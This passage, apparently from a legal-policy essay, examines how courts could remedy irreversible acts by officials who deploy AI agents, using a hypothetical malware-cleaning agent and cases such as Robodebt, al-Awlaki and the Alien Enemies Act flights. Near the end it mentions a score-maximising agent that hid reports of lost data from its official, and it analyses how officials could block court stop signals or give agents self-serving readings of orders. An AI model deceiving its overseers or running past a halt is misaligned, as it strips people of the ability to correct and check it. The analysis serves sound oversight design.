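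Other acts release information that nobody can retrieve. Suppose the agent copies infected folders to a server for analysts to study, but the server is open to the public and strangers download thousands of medical records. A judge can order the agency to close the server, but the strangers keep their copies. In March 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar material, and the government dropped its case because it no longer had a secret to protect. The same can happen to an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a file-sharing network about a week after Meta offered them to selected researchers.

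An institutional act can be irreversible because it disables the people who could reverse it or entrenches whoever ordered it. An official might tell the malware agent to leave a hidden way into every machine it cleans, including those of judges, newspapers and election offices, and then use that access to stay in power. In July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, used an emergency decree to remove the government of Prussia, the country's largest state, and take over its police. The ministers sued. In October a constitutional court ruled that he could take over their powers temporarily but could not remove them from office. They regained their titles and the right to represent Prussia in the upper house of the national parliament, but Papen's side kept the police, and Adolf Hitler became chancellor three months after the ruling.

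Courts can reverse an institutional act if they still function and officials still obey them. On 24 September 2019, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Prime Minister Boris Johnson's five-week suspension of Parliament was unlawful. Members returned the next day, having lost about two weeks.

### Is there still a case?

An owner who asked only for an order against an overnight operation may have no case once the operation ends. Under the mootness rule, a federal court dismisses a case when its decision can no longer affect the parties. Since *Southern Pacific Terminal v. ICC* (1911), the Supreme Court has made an exception for acts "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The act must end too quickly for courts to finish reviewing it, and the same challenger must reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Court considered two years too short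 for full review, so an eight-hour operation easily meets the first condition.

The second condition is harder to meet, and it makes the exception least useful for the gravest physical harm. An owner whose computer the agency cleans every month could satisfy it, but the family of a patient the agent killed could not, because that death cannot happen again.

Officials may also withdraw the standing instruction once somebody sues. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off its no-fly list during his lawsuit and said it would not put him back on the list based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously held that his case could continue because the government had not shown that it would not repeat the conduct. A judge would have good reason to be at least as strict about an AI directive, because an official can delete it before a hearing and retype it afterwards.

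A claim for money avoids mootness because the loss remains after the act has ended. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that a student whose public college had stopped him from speaking about his religion could continue his suit because he sought nominal damages, such as a dollar. But he was suing state officials, against whom Congress has allowed damages suits since 1871, and no law that broad covers federal officers.

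### Who would pay?

The malware owners would probably start with the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which lets people sue the United States when a federal employee's wrongful act would make a private person liable under state law. The owners could call the operation trespass or negligence. Since an AI agent isn't an employee, they would also have to identify a person who was at fault, such as the official who released the agent after seeing the test results.

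Even then, the government could rely on the Act's exception for "discretionary functions". Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Has Made It Difficult to Sue Immigration Agents* explains that the exception applies even if an official abused his discretion. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court considered a 1947 disaster at Texas City, where fertiliser made under a federal programme exploded aboard ships and killed more than 500 people. The Court held by four votes to three that the exception shielded the government from liability, because officials had made the relevant choices while planning the programme. Congress later paid compensation through a special law.

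The exception doesn't protect an official who breaks a definite rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court let the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine pursue a claim that officials had licensed it without test data the rules required. In the malware case, the decision to "go ahead where files are entangled" involved weighing hospitals against files, and the exception protects that kind of choice. The owners would have a better claim if the agency's own rules required a backup before each deletion and an engineer turned that step off. Because firm rules expose the agency to such claims, it has a reason to write as few of them for its AI as possible.

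The owners could try to sue the officials personally. American courts once allowed this even when the official was following a presidential instruction. In 1799 Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships sailing from those ports as well. Captain George Little seized the *Flying Fish* as it sailed from a French port. The Supreme Court held in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) that he owed damages, because the instruction could not make an unlawful seizure lawful. Congress later reimbursed him. Vladeck's *130. The Trump Administration Goes After Bivens* describes how courts supported damages suits against federal officers, mainly under state law, from the country's founding into the 1960s. In 1988 Congress ended most of these suits by making the United States the defendant in ordinary injury claims.

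People could still bring claims that an official had violated the Constitution, but only where judges would allow them without a statute. The Supreme Court first allowed such a claim in 1971, after federal narcotics agents unlawfully searched Webster Bivens's home. A court order could not undo the search. *The Supreme Court could deal a death blow to civil rights precedent* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Justice John Marshall Harlan, who wrote that for people in Bivens's position "it is damages or nothing". The Court allowed two more kinds of claim, in 1979 and 1980, and has allowed none since.

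In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent threw him to the ground and, after he complained, prompted a tax investigation. The Court rejected his claims. It reduced the test to whether there is any reason to think Congress might be better equipped than judges to create the remedy, and a judge can almost always find such a reason. A brief by the State of Missouri (2026) and eighteen other states, which want the Court to rule out new claims altogether, counts 11 refusals by the Court in the 42 years before *Egbert* was decided.

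The Court is now deciding *Nielsen v. Watanabe*, heard on 9 November 2026, in which a prisoner with a broken tailbone is suing a nurse who gave him only over-the-counter painkillers. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court considers whether to bar victims from suing federal agents* (2026) reports that the justices debated whether to narrow such suits further or reject them entirely. Two Democratic senators have proposed a law allowing damages suits against federal law-enforcement officers. Without such a law, the malware owners could sue a city police department's officers for an unconstitutional search, but would probably have no such claim against federal officers who used the same AI agent.

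Officials who can be sued also have qualified immunity. They don't pay damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, which usually means that a court had already ruled against an official in a case with closely similar facts. There will seldom be such a case when officials first use an AI agent in a new way. Since *Pearson v. Callahan* (2009), a judge can dismiss the claim for that reason without deciding whether the act was unlawful, which would leave the next official who does the same thing with the same defence.

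Presidents have more protection. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Supreme Court barred damages suits against them over their official acts, even after they leave office. *Trump v. United States* (2024), in which Justice Sotomayor posed her SEAL Team Six hypothetical, extended the protection to criminal prosecution. A former President has absolute immunity for using his core constitutional powers, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and no immunity for private acts. Prosecutors may not ask why he performed an official act. The officials who carried out his directive could still face prosecution, though he could pardon their federal crimes before leaving office.

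The supplier might be the best remaining defendant. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine who drowned in a helicopter crash sued the manufacturer over the design of the escape hatch. The Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers known to it but not to the government. An AI supplier might struggle to meet the first requirement, because nobody writes a precise specification of how a model will interpret "avoid unnecessary damage". No court has settled how this defence applies to AI.

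### The killing of Anwar al-Awlaki

In the case of Anwar al-Awlaki, whom an American drone killed in Yemen in 2011, lawyers tried both before and after the act. His father, Nasser, sued in August 2010 after news reports that his son was on military and CIA lists of people to kill. He asked for an order forbidding the killing unless his son posed an imminent threat and officials had no reasonable alternative to lethal force. (Court papers spell the family name Al-Aulaqi.)

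The father's lawyers conceded that no judge could review a strike as it happened. They proposed that the court set the legal standard in advance and enforce it afterwards, by punishing officials for contempt or awarding damages. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010), Judge John Bates rejected this too. He held that the father could not sue on his son's behalf, and that judges may not second-guess a military decision "with the benefit of hindsight". He admitted that it was "somewhat unsettling" that courts could not review a President's decision to kill a citizen abroad. Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates’ Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010) objected that a President could avoid review entirely by keeping secret whom he planned to kill.

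The strike on 30 September 2011 also killed Samir Khan, another American in the same vehicle. Two weeks later, a strike aimed at someone else killed al-Awlaki's teenage son, Abdulrahman. The families sued the officials who they said had authorised the strikes, including Leon Panetta, who had run the CIA and then the Defense Department.

This time the judge was willing to examine the claim but found she could offer no remedy. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the power to wage war did not let officials take a citizen's life "without any judicial review". She acknowledged in a footnote that this was inconsistent with Bates's ruling. She also thought the family had plausibly claimed that officials denied al-Awlaki due process. But both sides agreed that no statute offered the family a remedy, and she refused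 to extend *Bivens* to a case about military planning. She had ordered the government to show her classified evidence, but it resisted, and she dismissed the suit without seeing the evidence.

So no court decided whether the killing was lawful. The first suit asked for an order against the government, and the second asked for money from individuals. The families had followed the usual advice to sue for damages if they could not get an injunction, but it did not help them.

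Collyer's treatment of the other two deaths is more worrying for people whom an AI agent harms by mistake. She dismissed the claims for Khan and Abdulrahman because officials had not meant to kill them. At most, the officials had been careless, and carelessness does not violate the constitutional right to due process. An owner whose manuscript the malware agent misjudged would probably lose a due process claim for the same reason. Officials who give an agent vague instructions would be safer from such a claim than officials who tell it exactly whose files to delete.

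In other respects the malware owners are in a stronger position. Al-Awlaki was targeted abroad during an armed conflict, whereas the owners are at home and have lost property. Bates contrasted the father's suit with one the D.C. Circuit had agreed to hear, brought by Americans who said the US military had taken over their cattle ranch in Honduras. The Supreme Court later vacated that ruling on other grounds, but the ruling still suggests that judges find property disputes easier than targeting decisions.

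### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much a court can repair when the main loss is money. From 2015 the government used a computer program to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The program often took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The program would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and send her a debt notice. People who received these notices then had to prove the debt was wrong, often with payslips several years old.

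From early 2017, members of a tribunal that heard benefits appeals ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. Each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Deanna Amato also sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis.

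The later class action established that the government had claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts. Compensation can't undo those deaths, and it came late for people who had gone without food or borrowed money to pay the claimed debts.

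Robodebt was a simple program applied under a government policy, and officials could have stopped it on any day for more than four years. The tribunal rulings came early enough to protect most of the people it affected, but failed to because officials could comply with each ruling and still continue the program. A single binding judgment on the method in 2017 would have been worth far more than those rulings.

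### Investigating every strike

Israel's Supreme Court responded to irreversible acts by requiring an investigation after each one. A human-rights group had challenged the army's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza. In December 2006, in a judgment by Aharon Barak, the court ruled that targeted killings could be lawful under certain conditions. Soldiers need well-founded information about the target, must arrest him instead if they reasonably can, and may not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military benefit. After each killing, somebody independent must thoroughly investigate whether the army identified the right person and the circumstances of the attack. In suitable cases, the state should compensate innocent civilians who were harmed.

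This goes further than either American ruling, because the court treated the legality of each strike as a question judges could answer and set a standard before the next strike. It also means someone must examine a killing even when no relative can sue. But the court left the government to decide who would investigate.

An inquiry into an earlier strike suggests how much that can weaken the rule. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-tonne bomb on a house in Gaza City, killing Salah Shehadeh, a Hamas commander, and more than a dozen civilians, many of them children. The government appointed a commission in 2008, after human-rights campaigners went to court. The commission reported in 2011 that the harm to civilians had been disproportionate, blamed faulty intelligence, and recommended no prosecutions. Critics objected that two of its three members came from the army and the security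 service.

If an AI system selected the targets, each strike would be easier to investigate, because a good log would record the instruction, the data the system used and the alternatives it rejected, and investigators could rerun the decision. But an inquiry designed for a few strikes a month could not keep up with a system that selected hundreds of targets a day, so investigators would have to examine a random sample, along with every case in which somebody reported a civilian death.

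### Would the prospect of punishment deter anyone?

A judgment that comes too late to help the victims of one directive might still deter the next one. In *Nielsen*, the prisoner's lawyer told the justices that the prospect of being sued "has a powerful deterrent effect".

Suppose an official would gain 10 from an unlawful directive and would suffer 30 if a court punished him. He might estimate an 80 per cent chance that victims discover what happened, a 50 per cent chance that a judge then hears the case, and a 50 per cent chance that the judge imposes the penalty. The overall chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, so his expected penalty is 0.2 × 30 = 6. He expects a net gain of 4, so he issues the directive. To deter him, Congress would have to raise the penalty above 50 or the overall chance of punishment above one in three.

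The real chance of a damages judgment in a constitutional suit may be much lower. NHPR's *Supreme Court weighs effort to shield federal law enforcement as ICE complaints rise* (2026) quotes Mary Hampton Mason, who spent nearly 35 years at the Justice Department. She knew of one such judgment in 20 years that had survived appeal, out of "thousands and thousands" of cases. If there were only 2,000 cases, the chance would be 0.05 per cent, and the penalty in the example would have to exceed 20,000. Supporters of these suits reply that her count leaves out settlements, but an official may pay little in a settlement. James Pfander, Alexander Reinert and Joanna Schwartz found in 2020 that in more than 95 per cent of successful *Bivens* claims by federal prisoners, the individual defendants paid nothing.

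Deterrence works better on subordinates, who have less to gain. An engineer who would gain only 1 from going along with the directive, perhaps by staying on good terms with her boss, would refuse if her expected penalty were also 6. An official who needs her help then can't go ahead, even though the law doesn't deter him. If an AI agent does her work, the only people left to deter are those with a lot to gain.

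An attempt to seize power is worse still, because the person who succeeds can control the courts and prosecutors. Suppose a leader values power at 100 and, if he fails, faces an 80 per cent chance of a penalty of 30. If his chance of success is 50 per cent, his expected gain is 50 and his expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 12. If AI agents raise his chance of success to 90 per cent, his expected gain rises to 90 and his expected penalty falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4. The penalty needed to deter him rises from 125 to 1,125, and no legal system has punishments on that scale.

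People who seize power illegally sometimes face a court later. Chun Doo-hwan, a general who took power in South Korea after a coup in December 1979, was tried for it in 1996, after the country had become a democracy. The court sentenced him to death, another court reduced this to life imprisonment, and a presidential pardon freed him at the end of 1997. The prospect of two years in prison at the age of 65 would hardly have deterred a man planning a coup in 1979.

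These calculations assume that officials weigh only their own gains and losses. Many obey the law because they think they should or because they fear for their reputations, so a judgment can matter to them even if it carries no penalty. Mason herself thinks rogue officers are rare and blames most violations on training and agency culture. If she is right, a ruling that makes an agency change its procedures would prevent more harm than one that makes an individual pay.

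### What a late judgment can still change

A court's most useful power after the first operation is to end a directive that is still in force. Suppose the agency runs its operation every month against new malware, and 20,000 owners lose files each time. A judgment after the fifth operation comes too late for 100,000 owners but protects 20,000 a month from then on. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to find people likely to commit benefits fraud, violated the right to private life. The government stopped using the system and did not appeal.

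If a court sets aside one instruction, officials can still write another with the same effect. An owner who can show that the agency is likely to try again could also ask for a permanent injunction. The injunction should forbid the result itself, such as deleting personal files without the owner's consent, because an AI model can reword a banned instruction in seconds. Officials who disobeyed would be in contempt of court, which doesn't depend on *Bivens* or qualified immunity.

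Lawsuits can also establish what happened. The father's suits never went to trial, but in a separate case under the Freedom of Information Act, an appeals court in New York ordered the government to release much of the Justice Department memorandum that had approved the killing. It became public in June 2014. Facts sometimes take much longer to emerge. Fred Korematsu was convicted in 1942 for refusing to leave his home when the army removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast. A judge cleared him in 1983, after researchers found that the government had withheld evidence from the Supreme Court.

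Evidence of how an AI made a decision may not last even a year. Suppliers regularly replace old models, and once the version that deleted the manuscript is gone, nobody can rerun its decision. In the first days of the case, the owner's lawyers should therefore ask the judge to order the agency and the supplier to keep the model, its configuration and its logs.

A ruling that the operation was unlawful would also help victims of later operations, because officials could no longer say that the law was unclear. It would help even people who get no money from the case, since government lawyers would have to take it into account before approving another operation. A judge who intends to dismiss a damages claim under qualified immunity should therefore usually decide first whether the directive was lawful, which *Pearson* allows but doesn't require.

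Finally, a court may be able to take away the authority for a directive or, more rarely, the system itself. Setting aside the agency's policy on permitted uses would end its permission to send agents into private computers, unless Congress restored it. Courts have less experience with removing systems. In March 2022 a federal court in California approved a settlement requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected unlawfully from children. A judge could similarly order the malware agency to close every backdoor into the owners' machines and delete what it had copied. She would need technicians from outside the agency to check that it had complied, because officials who kept one copy of the agent and its access could start again.

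## Would officials and the AI obey the court?

A judge who sends outside technicians to remove the malware agent needs officials to let them in, and she has no police of her own to force them to. The United States Marshals carry out federal court orders, but they belong to the Justice Department, and the President can dismiss their leaders. Most officials obey judges anyway, and the best evidence about why comes from a study of cases in which officials disobeyed.

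### Contempt without punishment

Disobeying a judge's order is contempt of court, which judges can normally punish with fines or jail. Parrillo (2018), in *The Endgame of Administrative Law*, examined what happens when a federal agency disobeys. Published appeals decisions contain little about this, so his team searched a database that also covers trial judges' opinions. Among more than 12,000 results, they found over 650 in which a court had seriously considered holding an agency in contempt and 67 in which a judge had done so, counting findings later overturned on appeal. They also searched trial-court docket sheets since about 1990 and found more than 1,400 suits with contempt proceedings against an agency or official, roughly one a week, and 15 more contempt findings. Parrillo also interviewed about a dozen experienced lawyers, which made him confident that he had not missed an important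 case.

The punishments almost never lasted. On 13 occasions judges tried to fine an agency, and higher courts or other supervising bodies blocked the fines in all but three minor cases, which nobody appealed. Judges fined officials personally in nine cases, but the fines stood against truly disobedient agencies in only three, for amounts between $2,000 and $6,500 in 2017 dollars. In four cases a judge either jailed an official, for a few hours at most, or credibly threatened to. One of these cases involved Charles Sawyer, the Commerce Secretary whom the steel companies would sue a year later. In 1951 he used aggressive tactics to avoid complying with a judgment, and the D.C. Circuit came within two days of jailing him. The Supreme Court kept delaying the punishment until the other side settled at a large discount. Judges are much tougher on parties outside the federal government. One scheduled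 fines of $150,000 a day against IBM for failing to hand over evidence, and Pennsylvania's welfare department paid more than $1.2 million.

Parrillo concluded that contempt findings still worked, because they shamed people. Agency officials live among colleagues who believe in obeying courts, and most agencies depend on Justice Department lawyers, who need judges to trust them. He found many agencies that had delayed for months and then moved quickly once a challenger merely asked for a contempt finding. He quotes a report on the Environmental Protection Agency, whose managers took the threat "quite seriously and personally, even though the threat is not real". Higher courts have helped preserve the threat by never ruling that punishment is impossible.

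Parrillo also saw how shame could fail. It depends on a belief that disobedience is rare, and it affects only officials who care what their critics think. If the parties became polarised enough, he warned, members of one might see no shame in a contempt finding against their own side.

Most of the trouble in Parrillo's cases arose when a judge told an agency to do something, such as write a regulation, and the agency said it lacked the staff or money. Parrillo (2019) later found that the judge's main difficulty was learning why an agency was falling short and whether it could do more. An order to stop an AI agent should be easier to enforce, because officials can comply in seconds and have few excuses for not doing so, and a judge with a good log would be able to check by the next morning whether they had. But that may not deter officials who want to finish a task overnight, before the judge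 finds out.

### The deportation flights

The most serious recent dispute over obedience to a court also took place in a few hours. In March 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 ordering the removal of Venezuelans whom the government considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry*, which is highly critical of the officials involved, reconstructs what followed in *J.G.G. v. Trump*.

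Lawyers for some of the detainees sued at 1:12 a.m. on Saturday 15 March. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court in Washington opened a hearing at 5 p.m., asked whether flights were imminent, and adjourned at 5:22 so the government's lawyer could find out. One plane took off three minutes later and another at 5:45. At about 6:45 Boasberg told the lawyer that the government must bring back anyone covered by his order who was already in the air. His written order, entered at 7:25, barred officials from removing these people but did not repeat the instruction to bring back those in the air. The planes reached El Salvador just after midnight. More than 100 people removed under the proclamation apparently spent four months in a brutal prison there.

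The Justice Department lawyers handling the case had emailed the agencies that evening, warning them to keep the detainees on the planes "to avoid contempt". Two of their superiors, Todd Blanche and Emil Bove, separately advised that handing the detainees over would not violate Boasberg's written order, because they had already been "removed" from the United States when he entered it. After receiving this advice, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, decided to hand the detainees over. The department maintains that it complied with the order.

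As in the malware case, officials could do something within hours that was very hard to undo, and a debatable reading of the order was enough for them to continue. But the operation also required pilots, guards and managers, and it went ahead despite the lawyers' warnings. That is a reason not to overstate how much protection human subordinates provide, and therefore how much of it an agency removes by replacing them with AI.

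On 7 April 2025 the Supreme Court held that the detainees had sued in the wrong court, though it agreed unanimously that the government had to give them notice before removing them. Boasberg's order had still bound officials while it was in force, and later that month he found probable cause that some had committed contempt. A divided appeals panel threw out this finding. Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025) reports that the full D.C. Circuit voted 8–3 in November not to revive it, although several judges wrote that Boasberg could resume his inquiry.

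He did, and on 14 April 2026 another D.C. Circuit panel stopped him by two votes to one in *In re Trump* (2026). The majority thought that his order was too unclear to support a criminal charge and that he was doing a prosecutor's job. The full court vacated that ruling on 22 June and agreed to rehear the dispute, according to *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe* (Eakin, 2026). Boston 25 News' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* describes three hours of argument on 29 September, in which many judges seemed sceptical of the government. Judge Neomi Rao said she could find no comparable case in which a criminal contempt ruling had survived. The detainees' lawyer replied that no earlier administration had behaved this way. At the start of December the inquiry was still on hold, more than twenty months after the flights.

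The government also disputes who may prosecute officials for contempt. In an unrelated case in Chicago, Judge April Perry asked William Baude, a conservative law professor, whether she could appoint an outside lawyer to do so. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Showdown This Week*, a commentary hostile to the administration, reports that Baude said she could, while the Justice Department argues that only it can prosecute contempt cases. If the department is right, officials who defy a judge will be tried only if their colleagues in the government agree to charge them.

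Contempt is also weaker when the act is irreversible. In civil contempt, a judge can fine or jail someone until they obey, and a President cannot pardon it. But once the malware agent has deleted the last file, it is too late to obey. The judge could then only order compensation for the owners, if the government's immunity allowed it, or punish officials for criminal contempt, which a President can pardon.

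### Counting disobedience

Nobody appears to have a reliable figure for how often officials disobeyed judges in 2025 and 2026. The broadest survey, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026), documents the conduct that has led judges to stop assuming that officials act properly. In February 2026, a federal judge in Minnesota listed 210 violations of court orders across 143 immigration cases. This narrower count does not give a rate, because it leaves out the orders that officials obeyed.

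Some of these violations were probably mistakes by an overwhelmed agency. The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures* found that immigration petitions from people in custody rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 in January 2026. It also reported that officials deported a man to Honduras even though Judge Jason Pulliam, a Trump appointee, had forbidden it. Pulliam accepted that they had not meant to disobey and declined to pursue contempt, but he warned that repeated mistakes could eventually lead judges to find that officials had knowingly ignored them.

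AI could make accidental violations much rarer, since an agent can check a list of court orders before every removal. That check wouldn't solve the problem of deliberate violations. If hundreds of violations become public and nobody faces consequences, the belief that disobedience is rare will weaken, and Parrillo's account depends on that belief.

### Three kinds of agent

Officials who ignore a judge still need someone or something to carry out their directive. In the malware case, the AI agent does this, so whether the ruling is obeyed may depend as much on the agent's design as on the officials' respect for the law.

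An *overseer-only* agent obeys only its overseer, so a judge who wants to stop it has to order officials to tell it to stop.

An *order-respecting* agent takes tasks only from its overseer but refuses any that a court has forbidden. This is a narrow version of the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, which must often decide for itself what the law requires. An order-respecting agent leaves that to the judge and only has to work out what the court's order covers.

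A *court-stoppable* agent halts when it receives a stop signal from a court. The signal contains no other instruction, so a judge can't use it to give the agent a task.

No developer appears to have built a court's stop signal into a commercial agent, so the discussion below is based on reasoning about designs rather than on test results.

### When the overseer defies the judge

Suppose a judge orders a halt and the official in charge ignores it. An agent that obeys only its overseer will keep deleting. The judge could order the supplier, or the company that runs the servers, to cut the agent off, and a company with shareholders and lawyers might obey even if the official won't. If the agency runs the agent on its own machines, the judge may have nobody else to order.

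An agent that respected court orders would refuse to continue if it knew about the order and understood it as the judge did. But officials control most of what the agent reads. They could hide the order from it or claim that an appeals court had lifted it. They could also give it an interpretation that suited them, as Blanche and Bove did for Noem. If the order forbade the agency to "enter" any more computers, an official might tell the agent that its copies had already entered the remaining machines before the judge signed. An agent that trusted its overseer's lawyers would accept this. If it relied on its own reading, it would have to settle the kind of question that divided judges in the dispute over Boasberg's order.

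Officials can't argue about the wording of a stop signal sent to a court-stoppable agent, so their best tactic is to block the signal. Engineers can make that harder by having each copy of the agent halt unless it receives a fresh message from the court's server every ten minutes confirming that no stop is in force. At 70 machines a second, the agent could still enter up to 42,000 machines after officials cut the connection. Requiring a message every minute would reduce that to 4,200, but then even a brief fault at the courthouse would halt a lawful operation.

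All of these protections fail if officials can secretly run a different agent. A judge would need the supplier's records or an inspection of the agency's servers to find out whether they had done so.

### Forged orders

The foreign group behind the malware would gain a lot from a fake court order, because a halt would give it time to attack. The law professor Eugene Volokh has documented dozens of forged court orders that people sent to Google to get unwelcome pages removed from its search results. Officials in charge of an overseer-only agent can phone the courthouse before they act on an order, but an agent that reacts to a court within seconds needs a faster check.

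A digital signature would let the AI verify that an order came from the court. The court keeps a secret number called a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the text of an order to produce a signature, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the text. If a forger changes one word, the check fails. Each message should also carry a case number and an expiry time, so that nobody can record a genuine stop signal and resend it a month later.

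A signature can't protect against a stolen key or a judge who has been deceived. Requiring signatures from both a judge and a clerk would make a stolen key less useful. The type of agent affects how soon anyone would notice a successful forgery. If every copy of a court-stoppable agent halted at once, officials would call the court within minutes. But a forged order telling an order-respecting agent to leave 500 particular computers alone might go unnoticed until the foreign group used them.

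### Courts that disagree

Genuine orders can conflict as well. Colorado Politics' *District court judges weighing Trump policies face repeated slap downs* (2026), an article critical of trial judges, describes how Judge Brian Murphy blocked deportations to countries other than the migrants' own. After the Supreme Court suspended his order in 2025, he tried to enforce a second order that built on it, and the justices stopped him again. In June 2026 Judge Royce Lamberth blocked a prison policy on hormone treatment hours after an appeals court suspended one of his earlier orders. The new order relied on a different legal ground, so the suspension did not automatically cover it. The conflicting Anthropic rulings were easier to reconcile because they concerned different statutes.

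Officials directing an overseer-only agent have lawyers to sort out conflicts between court orders, though those lawyers will tend to prefer whichever reading lets the operation continue. An order-respecting agent would have to sort out the conflicts itself, so it would need to know which court outranks which, whether a suspended order still forbids anything, and whether a new order replaces an old one or adds to it.

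If a court can stop an AI agent, the main question is who may send the stop signal. Suppose 600 trial judges could each stop an operation, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so wrongly. There would be about a 45 per cent chance that at least one of them would wrongly stop it. Challengers would also look for the judge most likely to rule in their favour.

Giving one office control of the signal would be safer. Its clerks would send the signal when a judge with authority over the case ordered a halt, and withdraw it when a higher court suspended the order. During the Cambodia litigation in August 1973, such an office would have stopped the bombing for a few hours, between Justice Douglas's ruling and Justice Marshall's. It would also have gotten Douglas's order to the Pentagon in time.

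### A captured court

A court is captured when the people it should restrain, or their allies, control its judges. If an overseer trying to seize power also controls the courts, none of the three designs will stop him, because no judge will object.

Suppose instead that a faction has lost an election but still controls the highest court, and the new government is using AI agents to protect election computers from sabotage. The court orders the agents to stop. If the agents answer only to their overseers, officials could refuse, and many people would think they were right to. If the agents are designed to stop when a court orders it, they would halt and leave the computers unprotected.

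The faction might do even more with order-respecting agents. An order such as "do not withhold the voter files from the bearer" is grammatically a prohibition but works as a command, and an agent that read it literally would hand over the files. A stop signal has no wording to abuse, but halting an agent can be dangerous when it is defending a network or running a power station. Engineers would need to prepare a safe state for it to enter, such as handing control to human staff.

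Protecting against an overseer who defies the court therefore weakens protection against a captured court. The better choice depends on whether officials or judges are more likely to abuse their position, and an engineer designing an agent can't know that years in advance.

### What the overseer gives up

An agent that obeys a court is less corrigible, because its overseer can no longer direct it in every respect. This can cause trouble even when everyone is honest. Suppose a judge orders the agency to preserve the malware agent exactly as it was on the night of the operation, so that experts can examine it. Engineers then find a dangerous fault in the running copy. If the agent treats the order as a reason to resist changes, it will resist the repair. Conflicts of this kind led Max Harms to propose corrigibility as an AI's only goal.

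Developers could avoid this by training an agent to refuse forbidden tasks but never to resist shutdown or retraining. A defiant official could then have it retrained. The refusal would still help in the malware case, because he probably couldn't retrain and test the agent before morning, but it would help less against someone planning a coup over several months. Developers could use a restriction that the official can't remove, but engineers may then be unable to correct it if it's a bad one.

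The case for letting a court only stop the agent is that this takes much less power from the overseer. A corrigible agent already lets its overseer halt it, and giving a court the same power adds no new goal or source of tasks. The overseer can still shut down, repair or retrain the agent, and loses only the ability to keep it running against a judge's order. A mistaken stop leaves work undone, which could be disastrous if the foreign group attacked the hospitals. In most operations, though, officials could resume the work the next day, whereas nobody can recover a deleted manuscript.

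A second button at the courthouse would give the score-maximising agent a reason to mislead the judge, just as it misled the official by hiding reports of lost data.

Engineers could reduce this danger, though not remove it, by building the court's stop mechanism into the software that connects the agent to its tools, rather than into the AI model. On receiving the court's stop signal, the software would cut the connection, whatever the agent was doing. The model would not need to be trained to obey courts, so it could remain as corrigible as before. The court would have to trust whoever ran the software, so the supplier would be a better choice than the agency.

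### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents on how their models should behave, and neither provides for a court to instruct the model directly. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic names itself, the businesses that build on Claude, and users as the parties whose instructions Claude should weigh. Anthropic has the final say on safety, it explains, because current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not because it has any special wisdom. It adds that Claude would be behaving dangerously if it chose a different overseer for itself.

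In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, courts matter mainly as a sign of whether power is legitimate. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic is the one asking. Claude should consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process or by getting around legal and constitutional limits, whether others can still check that power, and whether anyone is concealing their actions. An official's instruction to ignore a court order would do poorly on these tests, and Claude might well refuse it. If Claude's normal chain of authority has been compromised, Anthropic wants it to stop helping and become passive, without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown.

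On paper, this makes Claude an overseer-only agent that can refuse on ethical grounds. It might refuse to help an official who was defying a judge, but it would be relying on its own view of what is legitimate, and the judge could stop it only through Anthropic or the customer. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model for a government customer could follow different rules.

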